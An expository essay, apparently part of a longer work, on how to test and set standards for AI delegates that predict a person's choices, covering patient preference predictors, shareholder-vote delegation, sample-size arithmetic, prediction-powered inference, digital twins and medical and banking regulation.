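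Some philosophers object that a program that predicts a patient's choice fails to respect the patient even when the prediction is right. For example, a patient might refuse resuscitation for religious reasons, while the program predicts refusal because of her age and education. These philosophers think a decision made for her should depend on her own values and reasons.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, propose a personalised version, called P4, to meet this objection. They would fine-tune a language model (train it further) on a person's own data, such as emails, medical records, earlier treatment decisions and answers to hypothetical choices. The result would be a digital twin that doctors and relatives could question. It would predict which treatment the patient wanted, how certain she was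 and how she wanted others to decide for her.

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that the ability to infer preferences should carry over to medicine once researchers have adapted and tested it. They cite evidence that language models can predict film ratings and survey answers, but concede that it is "no small leap" from those to life-or-death decisions.

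That argument combines two kinds of transfer. One is transfer of a method, where a language model may be able to learn someone's medical preferences from their medical choices, just as it learns their film preferences from film ratings. The other is transfer of the preferences themselves, where the model learns medical preferences from emails and shopping. This also requires the emails and shopping to contain evidence about what treatment the person would want. The method can transfer even if the preferences don't, and most of the studies cited in the argument's support concern only the method.

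Recent tests have mostly used medical choices as the source data. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, made 50 synthetic patients from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of living a long time, health limitations and cost. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers varied the number of examples, accuracy rose from 53% with five choices to 64% with ten and then levelled off. Synthetic patients may be more consistent than real ones, which would make their choices easier to predict.

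Language models don't always learn well from a person's past choices, even directly relevant ones. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models read 20 of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney and then predicted more decisions by the same person. The examples produced little or no systematic improvement. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions reached 82% accuracy when people had to choose a patient and 76% when they could remain undecided. The decisions did contain enough information to predict many of the person's other choices, so a delegate that got poor results from such a record might only need a different method of learning from it.

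NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports a higher agreement rate, 86.7%, between participants and its own prototype. The prototype also shows users the values behind each recommendation and points out inconsistencies, so it helps them deliberate as well as predicting their choices. If participants saw a recommendation before they gave their own answer, some of the agreement could be due to persuasion.

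### Objections to a personalised predictor

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that if a patient's messages include clear statements about treatment, her family and doctors would do better to read those statements than to rely on a personalised predictor. Fine-tuning a model on the messages strips out who she was talking to, when she wrote and whether she was joking. If her messages contain nothing relevant, the model falls back on patterns from the general population and may express them in her style, which makes a guess look like her opinion.

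Marchegiani's alternative is a retrieval system. It would search the patient's records for statements relevant to the decision and show them word for word, with their dates and context, leaving relatives and doctors to interpret them.

The second half of the dilemma is a serious problem. Experiments on digital twins support it, since the twins' answers were closer to the model's default than to the real people's answers. The first half is less convincing because evidence can be relevant without being decisive. Twenty remarks about hospitals, independence and pain might together favour one treatment even if none of them settles the question. A program could weigh the remarks more consistently than an exhausted relative, but it could also show them, so there is no good reason to replace the evidence with a predicted answer.

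Earp and colleagues accept that a model might fall back on its general training. They see this as a technical problem that developers may be able to reduce by choosing the right fine-tuning method, and they want to build and test the system. They give a similar reply to critics who say that a language model can't understand a patient's reasons. A daughter who remembers that her father refused ventilation can report his wish accurately without understanding his reasons, so they see no reason to demand more from a program.

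The argument from existing accuracy is weaker. The cited figure of about 85% for agents based on interviews is relative accuracy, which inflates every method's score. The same kind of agent predicted behavior in economic games no better than demographics did, and those games are more like treatment decisions because people have to give something up.

Checking the prediction is harder in medicine than in investing or voting. Judith could review a disputed vote the next day, but an unconscious patient can't review a treatment decision, and never will if she dies after doctors withhold treatment. Even if the patient recovers, her illness may have changed her view, so her later answer wouldn't prove what she wanted before. Earp and colleagues propose comparing how well relatives and programs predict the hypothetical choices people make while they are well and, where possible, choices made shortly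 before they lose capacity. Such tests can show which predictor is better on average, but they depend on people's hypothetical answers matching what they would want when they are actually ill.

Patients may also care how others reach the decision. Judith might want her daughter to decide even if a program would be more accurate, or might refuse to let anyone use her private messages. Earp and colleagues would make the system voluntary and let people choose which data it uses. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor, but many thought surrogates should control how it is used. The other five wouldn't use one because they based decisions on the patient's best interests. Some surrogates worried that hospitals could use predictions to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minority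 groups.

### What Judith's assistant can bring to the hospital

Facts about Judith's life carry over to medicine better than her preferences do. The facts available to the assistant include how much she could spend on treatment without selling investments, and perhaps that her daughter can't easily take time off work. The assistant can use these facts to prepare questions for the surgeon about costs and recovery.

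The assistant can also point out that she can't reverse an operation, but can usually choose surgery later if her doctors consider monitoring safe. An assistant with no answer from her therefore has less reason to press for an early operation. Monitoring may still be the wrong choice, since she might find years of scans more distressing than a scar.

Suppose Judith chooses monitoring and explains, "I sing in a choir, and I don't want to risk my voice while the tumour is this small." The assistant should save the whole sentence with its date and her diagnosis. A rule such as "avoids surgery" would be too broad, because she might accept an operation that didn't threaten her voice, or this one if the tumour grew.

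If Judith has a stroke six years later, that sentence may help her daughter explain how much singing meant to her. But it gives almost no evidence about whether Judith would accept a ventilator, a feeding tube or life in a nursing home. Only Judith could have supplied that evidence, by discussing those situations while she was well and choosing someone to speak for her.

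## How many tests a new domain needs and what they cost

Shareholder votes are the easiest of Judith's new decisions to test, because companies publish their ballots and she can vote on old ones without affecting anything. Suppose her provider wants to know how well the assistant predicts her votes before letting it cast any.

### Testing the assistant on old ballots

The provider should draw items at random from recent ballots at companies in which Judith owns shares, leaving out any that the assistant learned from. Judith should read the same documents she would have for a real vote, since the wording can change her answer. Routine items, such as reappointing an auditor, inflate the match rate, so the provider should report them separately.

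She has to answer before she sees the assistant's choice, or it may influence hers. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in an audit of two programs at Stanford. The programs predict which patients are likely to die soon, so that doctors can discuss future care with them. The researchers asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a patient died within a year or two, and compared their answers with the predictions. The doctors could already see one program's warnings in the medical records, and one doctor sometimes looked at them when answering about patients with rarer cancers. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this biased the results in that program's favour.

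Two weeks later, Judith should answer some items again to measure her test-retest ceiling, which is how often her two sets of answers agree. With 30 repeated items and 85% agreement, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points. Many people drop out at this stage. Only 18 of the 54 people in Li and colleagues' benchmark took the retest, and the researchers kept the results of 13.

The provider then runs the usual baselines on the same items. It also needs to weight each error by how much harm it would do. Suppose version A matches 80 of 100 votes, with 18 minor errors that count 1 point each and 2 grave errors that count 20 each. Version B matches 76, but all 24 of its errors are minor. A's errors add up to 58 points and B's to 24, so B is the safer choice despite its lower match rate. Before the test, Judith should say which errors are grave, so that nobody can choose the weights to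 suit the result.

The Stanford audit shows that a program can have similar match rates in two groups of patients but make different errors in each. One program agreed with the doctors on about 79% of patients, both on general wards and among hospitalised cancer patients. On general wards, it missed 31 of the 99 patients the doctors considered at risk and wrongly flagged 17 of the other 126. Among cancer patients, it missed 9 of the 79 considered at risk and wrongly flagged 15 of the other 35.

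### How many decisions

The usual formula for estimating a rate p to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

Estimating a match rate of 75% to within 5 points takes about 288 decisions (3.84 × 0.1875 / 0.0025).

| What the provider wants to establish | Decisions needed |
|---|---|
| A match rate of about 75%, to within 10 points | 72 |
| A match rate of about 75%, to within 5 points | 288 |
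| That a 12-point gain over a baseline is not chance | about 60 |
| That a 4-point gain over a baseline is not chance | about 480 |
| That grave errors occur in under 1% of cases, if none appears | 299 |
| The same, if one appears | 473 |

Comparisons with a baseline depend on items where only one of the two versions is right. If Judith's investment record corrects 12% of predictions and spoils 8%, the gain is 4 points, and the 95% interval excludes zero only after about 480 votes. If her own past votes correct 18% and spoil 6%, about 60 are enough. These gains match the invented test at the start, where the investment record retained a third of the gain from her votes. A provider could therefore show fairly quickly that Judith's votes help predict her other votes, but would struggle to show that her investments do.

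A delegate can get through a short test without a grave error by luck. If it makes grave errors in 1% of cases, the probability of none in n cases is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. By the same 5% threshold, a test of 72 decisions with no grave error rules out only rates above about 4%.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often an agent matches its user. The agents in the Stanford class matched 62% of their students' votes on average, but each was tested on only ten votes. With a 62% match rate and ten votes, the standard error for a single agent is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 10), or about 15 points. An agent that got six votes right could have a true match rate from about 31% to 83%.

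All these figures assume that the decisions are independent, but ballots often repeat the same question at different companies. If 288 votes come in groups of ten similar proposals, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.2, they provide as much information as 288 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 103, independent votes.

### What success in investing is worth

Judith's provider might argue that the assistant has already proved itself on her investments. Suppose the provider has tested it enough to be certain that it matches 75% of her investment choices. The best guess for her votes might then also be 75%, but match rates differ between domains, say with a standard deviation, τ, of 10 points.

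A beta distribution is the standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate. It has a mean m and a weight k, and its variance is m(1 − m) / (k + 1). It affects later estimates exactly as if the provider had already seen k test decisions in the new domain, with a share m of them matching. Setting the variance equal to τ² gives

k = m(1 − m) / τ² − 1 = 0.1875 / 0.01 − 1 ≈ 18

So even unlimited evidence from investing is equivalent to only about 18 test votes. Judith's 200 choices would be equivalent to about 16, and collecting more would add almost nothing. The provider would still need about 270 new decisions, instead of 288, to estimate her match rate on votes to within 5 points.

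| Standard deviation between domains | Value of unlimited source evidence at a 75% match rate | At a 90% match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 468 tests | 224 tests |
| 5 points | 74 tests | 35 tests |
| 10 points | 18 tests | 8 tests |
| 15 points | 7 tests | 3 tests |
| 20 points | 4 tests | 1 test |

If Judith then votes on 20 items and the assistant matches 12 of her votes, the combined estimate is (18 × 0.75 + 12) / (18 + 20), or 67%. Her 20 votes count for slightly more than all the provider's evidence from investing.

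The result depends heavily on τ, for which there is little direct evidence. When Li and colleagues predicted people's views on one topic from an interview about another, the standard deviation of accuracy across the three pairs of topics was 3 to 10 points, depending on the task and model. Those accuracies were averaged over 54 people, and accuracy for individual delegates would probably vary more.

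Medical AI offers a rough comparison. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a review of deep-learning studies that tested models on data from outside the original dataset. Most models did worse on the outside data, and in almost a quarter of the studies performance fell by more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 10 points. If the changes were normally distributed, the standard deviation would be about 7 points with an average fall of 5 points, or about 15 points with no average fall. Investing and voting are less alike than two collections of X-rays, so a standard deviation of 10 points doesn't seem too pessimistic for a delegate.

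The calculation also favors the source evidence by assuming that the match rate is as likely to rise in the new domain as to fall. If delegates usually do 8 points worse on votes than on investments, the estimate should start from 67%. A clean record on investments also provides almost no evidence about grave errors in medicine, because those errors are of a different kind.

A provider with many customers could measure τ by testing the same people in both domains. If τ were 5 points, success with investments would be as informative as 74 votes, which is enough on its own to estimate the match rate to within 10 points.

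### One person's time and everyone's average

The doctors in the Stanford audit took a median of one to two minutes per question about patients they already knew. At two minutes each, 288 votes would take Judith nearly ten hours, and treatment decisions about illnesses she has never had would take longer. She would have to repeat this for every domain, and perhaps after a change in her health or in the underlying model. Few people would agree to that to avoid 40 votes a year.

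Customers could instead share the work. If 1,000 people each voted on ten items, the provider would know the average match rate to within about 1 point. But Judith still wouldn't know how often her own delegate matches her. If the average is 75% and the standard deviation across delegates is 10 points, about one customer in six has a delegate that matches less than 65% of the time, and ten votes each are too few to identify those customers.

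Grave errors are even easier to miss in an average. The rate of grave errors across all customers can be below 1% even if one customer in 200 has a delegate that is gravely wrong every time.

Judith can still use the average as a starting point for her own estimate. With the same 10-point spread, it is worth about 18 of her own answers, as the investment record was. She can't add the two and count 36, because both are mostly evidence about how well this kind of assistant works in general.

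### Prices from surveys, hospitals and banks

Li and colleagues paid their participants more than $8,350 in total. That is about $52 per person per subject, averaged over three subjects and the 54 people they kept. Each $52 paid for an interview and an average of 11 test answers. At the same price per answer, 288 answers would cost about $1,400 for one person in one domain, not counting the cost of designing the test or analysing the results.

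In organisations, staff time usually costs more than the answers do. Lu and colleagues checked the two programs in three parts of Stanford's health system and recorded spending an average of 115 hours per setting, spread over eight to ten months.

| Task | Average hours per setting |
|---|---|
| Processing and analysing data | 48 |
| Asking doctors for answers | 24 |
| Organising chocolates as a thank-you | 24 |
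| Calculating sample sizes | 15 |
| Doctors giving and recording answers | 9 |

Some tasks took place in only one or two settings, so these averages add up to more than 115. The researchers estimate that they could repeat the work in about 75 hours, since much of the original time went into rewriting code and presentations. A company that tests delegates would similarly save time once it had built its software, but every principal would still have to answer questions.

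Lu and colleagues calculated that they needed between 19 and 176 patients per setting and ended up with between 114 and 338. That was enough for overall results, but many ethnic and age groups had fewer than ten patients for a particular measure, so the researchers treated differences in those groups as inconclusive.

The work required also varies a lot between sites. In *Implementation of an adaptable semi-automated nonventilator hospital-acquired pneumonia (nvHAP) surveillance system*, Swiss hospitals spent an average of 198 hours (range 55 to 437) installing and testing a program that finds possible cases of pneumonia. At every hospital, the test showed that staff needed to recheck the data going into the program. Even after this work, the community hospitals had too few cases to measure precisely how many the program caught. Judith similarly has too few medical decisions for a precise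 measurement, and spending more money won't give her more of them.

In 2017, a team at Duke University's health system estimated the cost at nearly $220,000 for implementing a single model at one institution and nearly $40 million for extending it to all US hospitals. *Comment on "The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending"* (Sendak, Gulamali and Balu, 2024) repeats these estimates and attributes the costs to the customised record systems that each hospital uses. The national estimate is only about 180 times the estimate for one institution, and the US has roughly 6,000 hospitals, so the national estimate can't include the full cost for each. Both estimates cover much more than validation.

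Some hospitals can't do this work at any realistic price. Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, said he didn't know of any US health system that could do the validation AI needs, according to Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024).

Banks have more experience because regulators have long expected them to check the models they use for lending and risk. In a survey of 100 senior risk leaders by the industry association RMA (2024), banks with more than $250 billion in assets employed an average of 115 people to validate models and wanted 18 more. Cost was the main obstacle to more validation for 69% of respondents. Banks save money by reviewing models lightly each year and validating them fully less often. More than 90% review their riskiest models annually, but only about a quarter validate them that often. Almost 90% have found problems through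 these lighter reviews, and 68% have had a review that led immediately to a full validation.

The average bank in the survey had 175 models. A provider with 100,000 customers in three domains would have 300,000 combinations of person and domain, too many to check each one the way a bank checks a model. It would have to test the shared software thoroughly and each person's delegate lightly, and concentrate on decisions where an error would matter. Banks don't always focus on what matters, and some complain of using scarce resources on unimportant models, according to *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*.

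### Letting predictions replace some answers

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines a few real answers with many cheap predictions. Suppose Judith votes on 72 items and another 928 are available. A second language model, the judge, reads all 1,000 and estimates how likely the assistant is to match her on each. The method then uses her real answers to correct the judge's average:

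estimate = λ × (average prediction on unanswered items) + average of (actual result − λ × prediction) on answered items

The actual result is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and λ controls how much the predictions count. Suppose λ is 1 and the judge predicts an 82% match rate on the unanswered items. On the 72 that Judith answered, it predicted 80% and the actual rate was 74%, so its prediction was 6 points too high. The corrected estimate is 82 − 6, or 76%.

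As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the predictions are biased. Bad predictions save no work, but they don't distort the estimate as long as the answered items are a random sample.

According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), when predictions are plentiful, the number of real answers needed falls by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation between predictions and results. With a correlation of 0.7, Judith would need about 147 answers instead of 288. With 0.5 she would need 216, and with 0.2, about what digital twins achieved in the mega-study of 19 experiments, she would need 276. The formulas also become less reliable with fewer than 20 real answers, and many principals would like to stop there.

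A high correlation may be hard to get, because a judge that could identify where the assistant misunderstood Judith would have information the assistant should have used itself. A judge without that information might still pick out the proposals that are difficult for any delegate, which could produce a moderate correlation.

Other customers' answers can help with this. In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) use real answers from related tasks to recalibrate the predictions, while still drawing a separate conclusion for each task. They found that this could substantially narrow confidence intervals when each task had few answers. If each customer counts as a task, the provider could train the judge on everyone's votes and use Judith's few answers to correct it for her, though nobody seems to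 have tried this with delegates.

### Can a digital twin take the test?

A provider might want a digital twin of Judith to answer test questions in her place. If the twin and the delegate used the same data and language model, they would tend to agree even when both were wrong about her, so the twin would need independent information about how she differs from other people.

In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested whether twins contain enough of this information to replace some of the people in a study. They reconstructed 12 classic experiments, each comparing people's answers under two conditions, using the 2,058 people in Twin-2K-500 and twins based on GPT-4.1-mini. Then they hid some of the human answers and tried to recover the lost precision with prediction-powered inference.

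For this, a twin must predict who will answer higher or lower than other people in the same condition. The median correlation was only 0.028. In one experiment, on how the wording of a choice affects decisions, the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well (0.94 standard deviations, against 0.76 for people), but the correlation was 0.003. In the experiment with the highest correlation, 0.26, the twins got the direction of the average effect wrong.

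Twins can replace a share of the human answers only if the squared correlation is larger than that share. Replacing 10% requires a correlation above √0.1, or about 0.32, which none of the 12 experiments reached. Wang and colleagues repeated the test 500 times for each experiment with different random samples, and at the original study sizes the twins never made up for the missing 10%. In a smaller design, with 114 of an intended 128 answers, the twins made up for the missing answers 17.8% of the time in the best experiment and no more than 3% of the time in the others.

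Many of these experiments have little to do with the personal information in the twins' profiles, so the researchers added an easier test, based on a survey in which Democrats and Republicans rated each other and guessed how the other side would rate them. Knowing someone's party should help a lot in predicting their answers. The best of six models, GPT-5.4, reached an average correlation of 0.22, and the largest improvement in precision was 6.9%. Newer models came closer to the human averages in all three model families, but in one family the correlation with individuals fell slightly.

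Before correction, GPT-4.1-mini's averages differed from the survey's by a mean of 46.6 points. Correcting them with just 25 people's answers reduced the difference to 15.0 points, and using 500 people's answers reduced it to 3.5. For Llama 4 Scout, the difference stayed near 30 points regardless of the number of answers. The corrected predictions were for a group of people who hadn't taken the survey, so these figures measure agreement with the survey, not accuracy for that group.

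The study estimated averages across people, whereas Judith's provider wants to know about one person. The results suggest that a few dozen customers' answers in a new domain might reveal a bias that all the delegates share, such as too much support for management. But the provider needs Judith's own answers to find out whether her delegate is wrong about her in particular.

### Choosing cases and stopping early

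Judith needs fewer votes if she casts most of them on items where the assistant's success is uncertain. Suppose the assistant's match rate is 95% on the easy half of the items and 55% on the hard half. The overall rate is 75%, and a random sample needs 288 votes for a 5-point margin. If she votes on 60 easy and 137 hard items, 197 votes give the same margin. The raw match rate in this sample would be about 67%, so the provider has to weight the two halves equally afterwards.

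*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends this idea with a method for choosing which predictors to consult and which cases to send to a person, given a fixed budget and the cost of each. Every case must have some chance of being selected. The assistant was 95% confident about the treatment that ignored family burden, so testing only the cases it was unsure about would have missed that error.

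The provider can also stop testing as soon as the result is clear, but only with a method designed for early stopping. An ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance, as *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out. If the provider checks the results at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the risk of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%.

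A sequential test avoids this by keeping a running score. Suppose the provider wants to distinguish a match rate of 80% from one of 65%, with a 5% risk of error either way. Each match adds ln(0.80 / 0.65), or 0.21, to the score, and each mismatch subtracts 0.56. The test ends in the assistant's favour at +2.94 and against it at −2.94. Fifteen matches in a row would be enough to pass. On average the test takes about 50 decisions if the true rate is 80%, and slightly fewer if it is 65%, compared with about 93 for a test of fixed length. The average rises to about 75 if the true rate is 73%. The test shows only which of the two rates fits better, so it can't replace the 299 trials for grave errors.

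### Running the delegate in parallel

Tests take the least of Judith's time when they use decisions she would make anyway. The assistant can record its prediction for each vote without showing it to her, and the provider can later compare it with how she voted. Hospitals use a similar procedure called silent validation, in which a program makes predictions about real patients but doesn't influence their care. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends it as a step between tests on old records and actual use.

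Parallel running also gives a realistic mix of decisions and works well with a sequential test, since the votes arrive over time. But at 40 votes a year, Judith would need more than a year for 50 decisions and over seven years for 288, by which time her views and the language model would probably both have changed. She could finish sooner by adding old ballots.

Once the assistant starts voting for her, she stops producing independent answers. To keep checking the assistant, the provider could hold back a random tenth of the votes and ask her to decide them before seeing its choice. That is only four votes a year, enough to notice a sudden large drop in accuracy but not a gradual decline. The provider might therefore hold back more in a year when she changes her instructions or it changes the model.

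Parallel running is almost never possible in medicine. Judith will probably decide about her thyroid only once, and a single match would be weak evidence. Any larger test would have to use hypothetical treatments, and 72 of them would take her nearly two and a half hours at two minutes each. The result would also apply only to the answers she gives while healthy.

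## How validation standards for delegates should be set

A test measures how often the assistant's decisions match Judith's, but someone still has to decide what match rate is high enough. That depends on how much a right decision would benefit her, how much a wrong one would harm her, and what would happen if she didn't delegate.

### The break-even match rate

Suppose Judith gains G when the assistant makes the choice she would have made and loses L when it makes a different one, both compared with deciding for herself. If the match rate is p, her average result is pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive when

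p > L / (G + L)

When an assistant casts a shareholder's vote, the gain is mostly the two minutes she saves by not reading the proposal. If a wrong vote bothers her as much as losing eight minutes, the loss is four times the gain, and the assistant has to match her more than 80% of the time for delegating to be worthwhile. If the loss is 99 times the gain, the break-even rate is 99%. For a decision about surgery, the rate would be higher still, because the time saved is tiny compared with the harm of a wrong choice.

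When errors differ in severity, L is the average loss per error, so two delegates can have different break-even match rates for the same task. In the earlier comparison, version A matched 80 of 100 votes but lost an average of 2.9 points per error, while version B matched 76 and lost 1 point per error. If a match is worth 1 point, A breaks even at 74% and B at 50%. A single pass mark of 80% would approve A and reject B, although B is worth 52 points per 100 votes and A only 22.

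These thresholds assume that Judith can decide for herself. If she were unconscious and had no delegate, a relative would decide for her, and relatives predict patients' hypothetical choices correctly about 68% of the time. A delegate with a 75% match rate would be far below 99% but still better than a relative, as long as its errors were no more serious.

### Correlated errors, reversals and referrals

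Suppose the assistant casts 40 votes a year with a match rate of 85%, and L is again four times G. Judith's average gain is 40 × (0.85G − 0.15 × 4G) = 10G. If the errors are independent, she will probably get a few wrong votes each year. If they all come from one misunderstanding, she has an 85% chance of gaining 40G and a 15% chance of losing 160G. The average is the same in both cases, and she may not mind the difference with votes. She probably would with investments, because losing all her savings is more than 40 times as bad as losing a fortieth of them. Where harm grows faster than the number of errors, the break-even rate has to rise, or Judith has to limit how much the assistant can do before she reviews its work.

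Delegates' errors can also be correlated across customers. One wrong vote seldom changes a result, so each customer might reasonably accept a low match rate. But thousands of delegates with the same bias could change the result, and customers who set their own thresholds don't account for that.

If Judith can reverse a decision, a wrong one costs her less. Let r be the chance that she notices an error in time and c the cost of undoing it:

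effective loss = r × c + (1 − r) × L

If a correct decision by the assistant gains the user G and an uncorrected error loses her L, where L is 4G, the assistant must be right 80% of the time for her to break even. If she notices three in four errors and undoing each one loses her half of G, the average loss per error is 1.375G and the break-even rate falls to 58%. But she has to check the assistant's work to notice errors. If checking each decision takes effort worth a quarter of G, the rate rises to 68%.

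The assistant can also refer decisions to her. In the invented test at the start, after learning from her other votes, it matched 78% of her votes, below the 80% it needs. If it cast all 40 votes, she would lose 4G on average. Suppose it matches 91% of the 22 votes that her stated principles and her answers about pay settle, and 62% of the other 18. If it casts the 22 and refers the 18, she gains 22 × (0.91 − 0.09 × 4), or about 12G. The standard should therefore apply to the match rate on decisions the assistant keeps. The provider has to fix the rule for referring decisions before the test, because otherwise the provider could exclude whatever the assistant got wrong.

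### When imperfect alignment is good enough

The break-even rule counts every mismatch as a loss, which is too strict if the delegate knows more than the principal. Judith bought a property fund, wrongly believing she could sell it any day. If an assistant had known better and refused to buy it, the rule would have counted the refusal as a loss even though it helped her.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) propose deciding whether to delegate by weighing how closely the agent's values match the principal's, how accurate the agent's beliefs are, and which decisions it can make at all (its reach).

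In one example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Alice can open it or leave it. Always opening it is her best strategy and earns her 2 on average. Bob can look into another box and rule out one of the three values. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, his choices would earn her 2.33 on average. But Bob values the contents either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability, and this reduces her average to 1.92. His information would raise her average by 0.33, but his different values lower it by 0.42, so she should keep the decision. If their values differed slightly less, delegating to Bob could be better for her.

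Herrmann and colleagues prove that letting an agent make decisions of every kind makes sense only if the principal, on learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, would come to share its preferences between options. Delegating one kind of decision requires less. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain when rain is certain and a 40% chance when dry weather is. Alice has no information of her own and thinks rain is as likely as not. She never does worse by letting this forecaster decide whether to take a bet on rain, whatever the odds. Yet if she learned that the forecast was 60%, she would know that rain was certain and want to accept some bets that the forecaster turns down.

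Reach can matter more than either values or beliefs. In another example, Alice and Bob think alike, but she has access to three boxes, worth an average of 0.67 to her, while he has access to five, worth an average of 1.9. She could pay him 1 per decision and still be better off. Similarly, Judith might have time to vote at ten companies a year, while her assistant could vote at all 300 whose shares she owns. Without the assistant, she would not vote at the other 290. But the assistant may never have been tested on those companies or their proposals, so greater reach can bring the distribution shift that makes a delegate less accurate. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that reach can also make things much worse.

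In one example, Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should hire Bob, but the payoffs they give don't support this. Bob charges $50, gives large sums less weight than Alice does, and can rule out one of four possible payoffs. His choices earn her an average of only $10 to $23 before the fee, depending on how he breaks a tie, so she should hire him only if he charges less than that.

The theorems assume that both parties maximise expected utility, which neither people nor language models reliably do. The method also requires estimates of the delegate's values and of the decisions it will face. For Judith's votes, those estimates would have to come largely from tests on votes, so the theory is more useful for deciding what to measure than for avoiding measurement.

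### Setting only the preferences anew

A provider could reduce the work by separating a delegate into two parts, one that predicts what each option will lead to and one that applies the principal's preferences to those predictions. In a new situation, only the preferences would need to be set again.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, studies when it is better to apply preferences after a program makes its prediction than to build them into the training. Suppose a program estimates the chance that a small thyroid tumour will spread. If Judith thinks a missed spread is nine times as bad as a needless operation, she should have surgery when that chance is above 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If she thinks it is four times as bad, the threshold is 20%. An estimate of 12% favours surgery at the first threshold and monitoring at the second, and the program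 doesn't need retraining. But if developers had trained it only to sort patients at the 10% threshold, the training would have done little to teach it the difference between 12% and 25%, so it would be a poor guide for anyone whose threshold was 20%.

Gans proves that training without preferences is at least as good for every decision problem of this kind if two conditions hold. First, building preferences in must make extra information less valuable to the program during training, so that its predictions become less informative. Second, the user must apply the right decision rule to the predictions. People often find that hard, in which case building preferences in can work better because the program does the calculation for them. Gans therefore recommends training without preferences when goals may change, and building them in when the main difficulty is making the decision.

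Both descriptions fit Judith. She may weigh risk differently in investing and in health, which favours separation. But people in the lottery experiment got worse results from their own written instructions than from a delegate that had seen their choices, which suggests many would struggle to set their own weights.

Separating predictions from weights would still save a lot of testing. A provider could check predictions about tumours against the records of thousands of patients and leave only Judith's weights for her to test. But separation can't make those weights transfer, and her investment record doesn't supply them. The program also has to predict every outcome she cares about. If it doesn't estimate how long her daughter would be away from work, no weight on family burden can correct the recommendation.

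Most current delegates don't cleanly separate predictions from preferences, because a single language model reads the profile and produces the answer. A provider could check whether preferences affect predictions by having the model estimate the chance of a complication with and without Judith's views on risk in the prompt. Her views don't affect the medical facts, so a different estimate would show that they had influenced the prediction.

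### What existing rules require for a new use

US law ties permission to sell a medical device to its intended use, and a major change in that use normally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Manufacturers can make smaller changes without a new submission for each one if they follow a plan that FDA reviewed as part of the original submission. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and what effects they could have. These plans are for improvements within the same intended use, so a program that measures thyroid nodules on scans could become more precise under one, but it couldn't start advising patients whether to have the nodules removed.

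The FDA has not yet decided how to treat generative AI. In August 2026, it invited comments on a discussion paper about risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the FDA's proposed scale as having two axes: how independently a device acts and how consequential a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports the scale but wants the FDA to exclude software that doesn't legally count as a device. An assistant that only helps Judith prepare questions for her surgeon might fall into that group.

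In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, the long-standing US guidance on models for banks. It advises banks to validate a model before its first use in most cases. When they extend a model beyond its original purpose, it advises them to consider further analysis and to review their controls. If an urgent need forces a bank to use a model before validation, the bank should pay more attention to the model's limits and might restrict its use. Banks should also consider what could make several models fail together, such as shared data or assumptions.

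This advice fits delegates well, but the guidance doesn't cover them because it excludes generative and agentic AI. When the agencies issued it, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said they planned to request information about banks' use of such systems. The guidance also sets no enforceable standards and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

*Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) published in November, partly fills the gap. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence. The OCC suggests classifying each use by its possible consequences, how much agency the bank hands over and how much human oversight remains. By that standard, a simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents.

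Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may assess each use before deployment and again after a material change, considering whether it can reverse the decisions. Monitoring may cover average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. The framework creates no requirements for banks. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, now have their own questions and risk tiers for examining AI.

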